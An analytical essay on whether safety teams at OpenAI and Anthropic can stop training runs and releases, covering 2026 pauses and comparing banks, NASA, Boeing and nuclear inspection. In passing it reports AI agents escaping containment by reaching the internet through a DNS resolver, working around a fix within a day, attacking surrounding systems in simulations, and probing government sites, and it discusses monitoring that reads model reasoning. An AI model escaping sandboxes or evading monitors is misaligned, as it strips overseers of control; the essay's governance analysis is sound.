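OpenAI's best-known promise to a safety team was to give it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. OpenAI made the promise that month when it announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, which was to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people.

OpenAI's promise to give the team 20% of its 2023 computing power was smaller than it sounds. If a lab's computing power doubles every year, that amount is 10% of the total after one year, 5% after two and 1.25% after four. OpenAI also didn't say how much the team would get in any particular year.

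Even so, the team apparently never got close to that amount of computing power. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Leike wrote that month that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. By then both leaders were leaving, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into its four-year project.

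OpenAI's Superalignment team did research and never had the authority to block a release, so the company didn't lose a safety veto when the team ended. The team had a public promise of chips, two famous leaders and a deadline, but because management controlled its budget, nobody else could make OpenAI keep the promise. A promise of a fixed number of chip-hours each quarter, with any shortfall reported to the board, would have been much easier to check.

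OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote the company's mission among staff and the public. The team had six or seven members and could not stop a release or a training run. When OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026, its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist", and the others moved to different teams. OpenAI described this as routine reorganisation, which may be true. The loss of such a small team with no power to stop anything is weak evidence about catastrophic risk, but it does suggest that a team whose only job is to keep a company true to its purpose has little protection when managers reorganise.

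The preparedness team is a more serious case, because it tested for catastrophic dangers. OpenAI created it alongside the Safety Advisory Group in its first framework, in 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI denies this, but the two agree on how the work is now organised, and nobody seems to have lost a job. OpenAI told Constantin that separate leaders handle cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself. They all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

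### From months of testing to days

A safety team can keep its staff and still lose the time it needs to test a model. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the work, that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months. Some testers of a later model, o3, had less than a week.

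OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. It made the same case in the framework it published four days after the report, presenting scalable tests as a way to keep up with more frequent model updates, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Automated tests can check more in a night than a person can in a month. But they mostly look for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and the GPT-4 tester described dangers that took people weeks to find.

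The testers in these reports seem to have had no right to more time. A rule that made the launch wait until they said they had finished would give them real power to stop it without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

### How Anthropic's wording on pausing changed

A written rule can give testers indirect power even when they have no veto. If the rule requires the company to stop at a certain test result, the employee who reports that result starts a process her bosses have promised to follow.

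Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into safety levels and said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay from 2026, points out that the policy also reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them. A longtime critic quoted in the essay recalls employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Ulysses sailing past the sirens.

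Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, replaced some numerical thresholds with descriptions. SaferAI, an organisation that grades companies' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 within a week, and to 1.7 a year later.

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, replaced the commitment to pause with regular risk reports, outside review in certain cases, and a roadmap of safety goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but nonbinding. Some safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry. TIME reported that day that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

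The old wording required a tester to show only that a model had become too capable for its safeguards, but the new wording also requires executives to agree that the company is ahead of its rivals. With several labs releasing competing models every few weeks, executives could nearly always say in good faith that the company isn't far enough ahead to stop.

Anthropic mainly justifies the change by pointing to less careful rivals. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". GovAI largely agreed, noting that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard and preferring an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But it warned that the many companies that had copied Anthropic's policy might now back away from their commitments too.

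*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic's valuation was higher at each loosening, rising from about $4 billion in 2023 to $380 billion in February 2026. This is weak evidence that money caused the changes, because the valuation rose so steadily that almost any revision would have coincided with a higher one. The essay argues more convincingly that investors were paying for fast growth, which a long pause would interrupt. Kaplan's explanation is compatible with this, because the competitors he worried about were also competing for customers.

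The old promise was probably never as strong as employees believed. According to the essay, a prediction market first put the chance that Anthropic would ever pause under the policy at roughly a third, and the figure fell with each revision, to about 2%. Anthropic did follow the policy without pausing in May 2025, when it added stronger security and filters to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a more dangerous level. The rule gave testers enough power to make the company add safeguards, but nobody found out whether it could have stopped a training run.

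### OpenAI's narrower framework

OpenAI has kept its rule about stopping but left it out of the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, the legally enforceable document. OpenAI designed the framework to meet "baseline legal requirements".

Not For Private Gain compared OpenAI's older and newer Preparedness Frameworks and found that the newer one leaves out two provisions. The older framework tells OpenAI to stop further development when a model reaches the Critical level. It also makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough.

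OpenAI could drop its rule about stopping at Critical without breaking the framework it wrote for California. It would be normal for a legal department to promise regulators no more than it must. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, which is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the company has scrapped its older rules.

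### The pauses of 2026

The evidence that companies will stop is much better than it was a year ago. OpenAI halted or delayed work several times between July and October 2026.

| What stopped | How long | What prompted it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks from late July | The Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI named no team |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The break-in, and a wish for more evidence that models behaved | OpenAI named no team |
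| Astra work that fell short of stricter security | From 7 August, with some still paused on 18 August | Internal tests | OpenAI applied a rule in its framework |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | An agent's escape on 20 September | OpenAI named no team |
| The launch of a new version of Astra | Shelved in October | The model failed safety tests | Not public |

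Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well, was the riskiest work to continue because the models practised with tools they could misuse. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research clusters, then checked each job before letting it restart. The company says this came at "great cost" and delayed frontier research, but gives no figure.

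Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety. Anthropic saw no need to pause, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. OpenAI stopped some of its most important work while its main rival carried on. This counts against the claim that no lab can ever slow down alone, though stopping for two weeks is much easier than stopping for six months.

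Safety staff came closest to stopping work themselves in the case of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that after a few days of tests, the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities. It announced this the next day and paused work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. The testers' result triggered this requirement, and management complied within about a day.

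But the rule still didn't define those safeguards, a gap already noted in the critique of the 2025 framework. OpenAI ended up writing the standard while deciding which Astra jobs could meet it.

OpenAI had substantial evidence for going ahead. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did. These are the company's own tests, and Astra still failed to refuse about one in 12 of the cyberattack requests, although other safeguards might catch those.

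OpenAI released Astra on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), 27 days after it announced the finding. If Astra added 10% to revenue, like the model in the earlier example, the delay would have cost about $370 million, or less than 1% of a year's revenue. The real cost could be lower, because the model might not have been ready in early August anyway.

OpenAI also limited Astra's strongest cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Anthropic has gone further with Claude Mythos, which by June 2026 it offered by invitation to roughly 200 vetted organisations. Limiting access costs much less than stopping, and *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that Mythos's exclusivity became a selling point. A restricted release can reduce danger, but it shows little about whether a company will give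 up money.

### Who decides when to restart

OpenAI's second training pause suggests that its first one may have ended too soon. On 20 September, 23 days after the company restarted its largest training run, an agent working on a search task accessed the internet without permission. It sent questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numbers. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, notes that this was the first escape OpenAI had reported since it announced tighter security on 18 August.

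OpenAI said in its technical report that it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming (simulated attacks on its own systems). In a statement quoted in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company said it would resume "only when we are confident" in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. OpenAI didn't say in either place who has to be confident. Micah Carroll, a preparedness lead, announced on X that the most capable models remained stopped. Safety staff were therefore clearly involved, but the post doesn't show that Carroll or the team could have kept the models off if management had disagreed.

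Training resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The public didn't learn of this until 23 October, when OpenAI said it had tightened security and barred internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so outsiders could not have objected to the restart for the first three weeks.

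Stopping after an incident is comparatively easy because everyone can see the damage, and another break-in would also be bad for business. The harder decision is whether to restart a week or two later, when the engineers say they have fixed the problem and expensive chips are sitting idle. If a safety team can order a stop but management alone decides when to restart, management can keep every stop short.

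The US government forced the most sudden halt of 2026. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos. The order came after Amazon's chief executive took the White House a report of a way round the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't tell in real time which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended both models worldwide within hours, showing that a lab can withdraw its best products quickly when it has no choice.

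### A stop button for on-call staff

The 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face break-in gives its safety, security and research teams the decision to pause. After a severe alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

This is the strongest stopping power that any of the three companies has publicly given to ordinary employees. Silence or doubt now leads to a pause, without anyone first having to persuade an executive. The rule covers reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, it also covers all other tool use. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system of that name stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself fails.

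A default like this is worthwhile even if nearly all alarms are false. If each unnecessary pause wastes $200,000 of computing time and each real escape would do $500 million of damage, pausing makes sense as long as more than one alarm in 2,500 is real.

The same arithmetic could apply to releases. If a week's delay costs $100 million and a catastrophe would do $500 billion of damage, waiting makes sense whenever the chance that it prevents a catastrophe is above one in 5,000. Yet OpenAI's rules let the chief executive decide on a release without waiting for the advisers.

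The on-call teams' power is also limited. They depend on alarms from software that relies partly on reading what a model writes as it reasons. Not For Private Gain mentions a rumour that Astra uses a technique that makes the model cheaper and smarter but harder to monitor. If that is true, the model's designers reduced what the safety staff can see without changing their formal powers. Management also controls the careers of the people on call, who might become reluctant to pause a run after being wrong several times. OpenAI could reduce that reluctance by promising never to count a false alarm against anyone.

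The monitoring may be harder to cut than the Superalignment team's chips were. At an overhead of about 20%, a lab that spent $5 billion a year on the monitored activity would pay about $1 billion for monitoring. To save that money, someone would have to change or break the rule requiring it, which colleagues would notice more easily than a manager quietly withholding resources from a separate research team.

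### Whether spreading safety work makes it stronger

Companies that break up a safety team usually say the work continues elsewhere, and there is a serious argument that this is an improvement. A separate team may hear about a model late and have little influence over the engineers who build it. A biologist or security expert who works beside those engineers can catch a problem while it's still easy to fix. OpenAI told reporters in August that it was introducing safeguards earlier in development, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), which is hard for a separate team to do.

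How likely safety teams are to raise the alarm depends on the kind of danger. Suppose a lab has five teams that work independently, and each has a 50% chance of noticing a warning sign. If one team is enough to raise the alarm, the chance that somebody does is 97%. But if someone must combine three clues to see the danger, and each clue is held by a different team with a 50% chance of passing it on, the chance that all three reach the same person is 12.5%.

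In the Hugging Face break-in, the leaders who handled the server crash didn't know about the message board that another team had seen. A central team might also have missed the connection, but it would have been responsible for looking for it. OpenAI reorganised its preparedness work within weeks of the break-in, an odd time to leave information divided among several people. The Financial Times described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing.

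OpenAI can reply that Jain, as head of safety, now sees all of the safety teams' work. That helps if she has time to read it and staff who can combine the findings. It also makes her position very important, and OpenAI has put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who is also responsible for research. If Glaese has to choose between a research deadline and more testing, nobody on the safety teams ranks high enough to overrule her.

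Safety specialists spread across teams can still have the power to stop a launch, as long as someone central collects their warnings and they can take disputes to someone who isn't responsible for the launch. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could hear those disputes. Spreading the three risk leaders across the company would probably strengthen safety if each could send the committee a written objection that put the release on hold until the committee answered. Without that right, each can be outvoted in a different meeting, and the committee may never learn that all three were worried.

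## What safety officers in banks, aviation and spaceflight achieved

Frontier labs have had formal safety teams for only a few years, too short a time to show how those teams behave under sustained pressure. Banks, aircraft makers, nuclear operators and NASA have for decades employed people to restrain their colleagues, and investigators have documented some of the failures almost hour by hour.

### Risk officers in the 2008 financial crisis

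A bank's chief risk officer has much the same job as a head of safety at an AI lab. Traders earn bonuses from bets that usually pay off and occasionally ruin the bank, and the risk officer has to limit those bets even in years when nothing has gone wrong.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured the standing of risk officers at 72 listed American banking groups, which held 78% of the industry's assets in 2007. Their index combines six facts. Four are whether the bank had a risk officer, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board committee overseeing risk had an independent member with financial experience, and whether it met more often than average. They compared this index with each bank's "tail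 risk", the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of days in a year.

Banks with stronger risk management before the financial crisis did better during it. In 2007 and 2008, a bank one standard deviation higher on an index of risk management strength had about 11% lower tail risk, meaning its shares fell less on their worst days. Between 1995 and 2010, the difference was 5% to 13%, depending on the method. The average bank's shares fell 4.7% on those days, so stronger risk management was associated with a fall of 4.1% to 4.4%.

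Banks with more powerful risk officers took fewer risks, even when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time to remove any lasting differences in culture. A bank that became more cautious in a particular year could still have both cut its risks and given its risk officers more power. Further tests suggested that this couldn't explain the whole result, though the researchers accept that the effect of the officers is very hard to separate from the effect of the bank's own caution.

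Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied 372 American banks and found out whom the risk officer reported to at 85 of them, mostly the larger ones. Compared with otherwise similar banks, shareholders' returns from July 2007 to December 2008 were about 24 percentage points higher where the officer reported directly to the board and about 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive. Giving the officer a seat among the top executives made no significant difference.

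Those are very large effects, but only seven banks had an officer who reported to the board and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. Two or three unusual banks could have produced much of either result. The researchers also say they had no valid statistical way to rule out hidden differences between the banks. Share returns measure only the losses of a bank's owners and leave out what the crisis cost everybody else.

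Their figures on board risk committees are also suggestive. Having a committee was associated with worse returns, but returns improved with each meeting it held. They estimate that a committee had to meet six or seven times a year before its bank did better than one with no committee, and the average committee met about four times.

### When the law required a risk officer

The banks in those studies chose how to organize their risk oversight, but after the crisis Congress set minimum requirements. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion of assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well.

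*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used the law as a natural experiment. It compared banks that had to create these positions with banks that already had them, and with banks just below the size limit. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), the researchers' summary of their final results, reports that 3% of 120 statistical tests showed significantly lower risk after a bank complied, 14% showed higher risk, and 83% showed no significant change. The tests reuse the same banks, so the 14% is poor evidence that the new officers did harm, but there is also no sign that they helped.

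This is better evidence about cause than the earlier studies offer, because the law forced the change. But the researchers could see only whether a bank had a risk officer, not whether anybody listened to that officer. Ellul and Yerramilli also measured the officer's standing in the bank. By their looser definition, every bank in their sample had a risk officer by 2008, so simply having one can't explain which banks did well.

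Appointing a risk officer can even make colleagues less careful. Kim Pernell and two other sociologists studied the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that those with a chief risk officer made more use of the riskiest derivatives, according to the University of Toronto. Pernell argues that risk managers had lost influence in the boom of the 1990s and regained it by promising to raise profits for a given level of risk. Other managers may also have become less careful because they thought someone else was handling the danger. An AI lab's safety team could likewise encourage risk-taking if it gains influence mainly by making products easier to sell.

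The White House has asked AI companies to have an internal safety team and hold a board committee meeting by set deadlines. These measures closely resemble what Dodd-Frank required, and the banking evidence suggests that they will achieve little unless the new people have some power.

### How Thiokol gave up its veto over Challenger

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that freezing weather was forecast for the next morning's launch. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later said that sealing a joint with a cold, hard O-ring was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The O-rings had never flown below 53°F (12°C), and the forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C).

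The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident took testimony from nearly everyone involved in the decision to launch. In a telephone conference the evening before the launch, Bob Lund, vice president of engineering at the contractor Thiokol, recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F. George Hardy, a NASA manager, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice, so Thiokol had a veto at that point.

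Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went over their sketches and photographs again until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior executive present, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the final decision without asking the engineers, and Thiokol told NASA to go ahead. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

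The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself "in order to accommodate a major customer". According to the Online Ethics Center's account of Boisjoly's experience, managers also feared losing Thiokol's position as the only supplier of the boosters. NASA had reason to be impatient too, because it had already delayed the launch five times, according to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*.

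Contractors normally had to show NASA that they were ready to fly, but that evening, Lund testified, they found themselves trying to prove that the motor would not work, and they couldn't. Boisjoly could point to damaged seals from earlier flights but had no figures for the risk. Engineers who think there is a 10% chance of losing the crew are right to stop a launch, even though the shuttle would probably come back safely. If they have to prove that the launch will fail, they will be forced to give in.

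Four senior officials who could have cancelled the launch, including the launch director, told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known.

NASA had a safety organisation, but nobody thought to invite anyone from it to the telephone conference. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency. Of the chief engineer's 20 staff, one spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. Marshall had also been losing safety staff while the number of flights rose.

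Those staff might have noticed that the seals were getting worse. Only one of the shuttle's first nine flights had O-ring damage in these joints, but more than half of the next 16 did. In 1985 the manager of the booster project imposed a formal constraint on launches because of a damaged seal, then waived it for six flights in a row without senior officials knowing. By then NASA and Thiokol had come to treat the flaw as an acceptable risk.

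### Columbia and NASA's independent engineers

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its seven astronauts on 1 February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request, partly because foam had hit earlier shuttles without disaster.

The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would set engineering standards and have sole power to waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. Under these rules, the manager of the booster project could not have waived the launch constraint in 1985.

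The investigators used the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which began after the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963, as one of their models. The manager of a submarine project may choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has accepted. The navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost only one since then, and the programme had not certified that submarine. Better technology must explain some of that improvement, and the navy, unlike an AI company, doesn't have to worry about a competitor selling a product first.

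NASA created an independent authority in 2005, then reorganised it in 2006 to work through the engineering departments of the agency's centres. The authority could still report to the chief engineer without going through the project managers. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both advised against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam could still break off its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle.

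Discovery returned safely, but one good flight is very weak evidence that Griffin was right. Even if the risk of disaster had been 1 in 20, the flight would probably have gone well. NASA's independent engineers still had no final veto, but unlike in 1986, the person accepting the risk knew about the objections and had to answer them openly.

### Boeing employees who certified Boeing's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft. It therefore lets some of the manufacturers' employees approve designs and test results on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, and they dealt with the agency directly. A 2005 rule let companies choose the employees themselves and manage them as a unit, and Boeing began working this way in 2009. About 1,500 Boeing employees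 came to hold this authority, and roughly 45 FAA staff oversaw them.

An employee in Boeing's unit had legal power to refuse an approval, a power that safety testers at frontier labs don't have over a release. But Boeing paid her, and its managers decided whether she was promoted. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey covered only people who chose to answer, and those who perceived pressure didn't necessarily give in to it. Both figures are still high for people whose job was to represent the regulator.

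Boeing was then finishing the 737 MAX. New flight software could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and had called the result catastrophic. Certification assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Congressional investigators found that Boeing had not shared the test result with the FAA, and that employees with delegated authority had failed to pass on other safety concerns. Boeing also had a financial reason to present the aircraft as needing little new training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed time in a simulator.

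Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA also failed to ask about changes that had made the software more powerful, so the pressure on the unit did not cause the crashes by itself. But the legal right to refuse an approval gave no protection when the people who held it did not use it or know enough to use it.

A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the people in these units and assign them FAA advisers, and it allows fines for managers who interfere with them. Boeing separated the unit's management from the rest of the business. In 2024 an expert panel set up under the law found that this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, because managers could still affect the unit's pay and decide whom to lay off first.

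### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 killed nobody directly, but American nuclear companies concluded from it that an accident at any one plant could close them all. By the end of that year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another. Teams that include engineers from other companies visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The institute shows the grades to the industry's chief executives, and the companies' shared insurer considers them when setting premiums.

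How often a reactor shuts down automatically without warning is a good measure of how well people run it. The average American reactor did so about seven times a year in 1980 and less than once a year by the end of the 1990s. Government rules also became stricter and operators gained experience in that period, so the inspections can't explain the whole fall. But the fall of more than 85% is far larger than any improvement the bank studies found, and it was the improvement the inspectors had been pressing for.

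The inspectors sometimes needed the regulator's help. They criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the owner's board that the company's leadership was to blame, and the chairman and president left in 1988. The inspectors had understood the problem before the regulator did, but management took them seriously only after the shutdown stopped the plant from earning money.

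### What the labs have and what they lack

Safety staff did best in these industries when they reported to someone who wasn't responsible for the product. This was among the strongest findings in the bank studies, though it rests on very few banks. NASA's safety office lacked such a reporting line in 1986. OpenAI's present structure looks like that of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, because Mia Glaese is responsible for both research and safety. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is separate from management, but that independence won't help if the committee learns of a danger as late as NASA's launch director did. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's testers also report to executives who want to release models.

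A protected budget would have stopped NASA from letting its safety staff shrink. No frontier lab has publicly given its safety team money or computing power that executives cannot take back, a problem OpenAI's Superalignment team ran into. The expert panel's finding about Boeing suggests that a protected budget is not enough, and that someone outside the business should also set the pay of people who can stop a release.

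An outside regulator gives managers a reason to listen to their own inspectors. The FAA can ground an aircraft, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a reactor. The European Commission can restrict the sale of an AI model, but companies don't need approval from any American agency before releasing one. The auditors that AI companies have promised to hire would be in roughly the same position as the inspectors at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant before the NRC shut it down in 1987.

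Frequent small failures let an industry see whether its precautions work. About 70 American reactors had roughly 500 unplanned shutdowns in 1980, so a safety measure that prevented a quarter of them would have had a noticeable effect within a year. AI labs now have small failures too, though California accuses OpenAI of disclosing only some of its failures. If every lab reported such events in the same form, outsiders could compare labs and see whether each was improving.

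But people can also draw the wrong lesson from small failures. Each shuttle that returned with a damaged seal made the damage seem more normal. Ellul and Yerramilli similarly found that the banks that suffered most in Russia's 1998 financial crisis did not strengthen their risk management afterwards any more than other banks did. Someone with no stake in the schedule has to decide what counts as a warning, which is why the Columbia investigators wanted to take that decision away from project managers.

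OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alarms is better than NASA's practice in 1986 because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. OpenAI's rules for releases do not do this.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear companies had little to lose by sharing their mistakes because most of them sold electricity in separate regions and didn't compete for customers. An accident at one would also have hurt the rest. AI labs compete for the same customers, and a lab that describes how its agents escaped may reveal how it trains them. A rival's accident might also bring a lab new business, at least until the accident led to a ban on all labs. Peer inspection would therefore be harder to start among AI companies, though a shared insurer or a regulator could require it.

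Engineers also knew what they were looking for. An O-ring that fails in the cold will fail in the same way next winter. Unlike an O-ring, an AI agent can find a way around a repair, as OpenAI's agents did within a day when their tests restarted in July 2026. Labs also replace their models every few months, while a reactor runs for decades, so what inspectors learn about one model may not apply to the next.

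The biggest difference from AI is that these industries mostly reformed after people had died. NASA lost 14 astronauts before it gave its engineers an independent way to report to its leadership, and Congress changed the aircraft certification rules after 346 deaths. An AI lab may not get the chance to reform after the kind of catastrophe it warns about. Three Mile Island is a more hopeful precedent, because it frightened the nuclear industry into changing without directly killing anyone. The Hugging Face break-in could prompt similar changes in AI, but the banks' experience after 1998 shows that companies can survive a serious scare without changing much.
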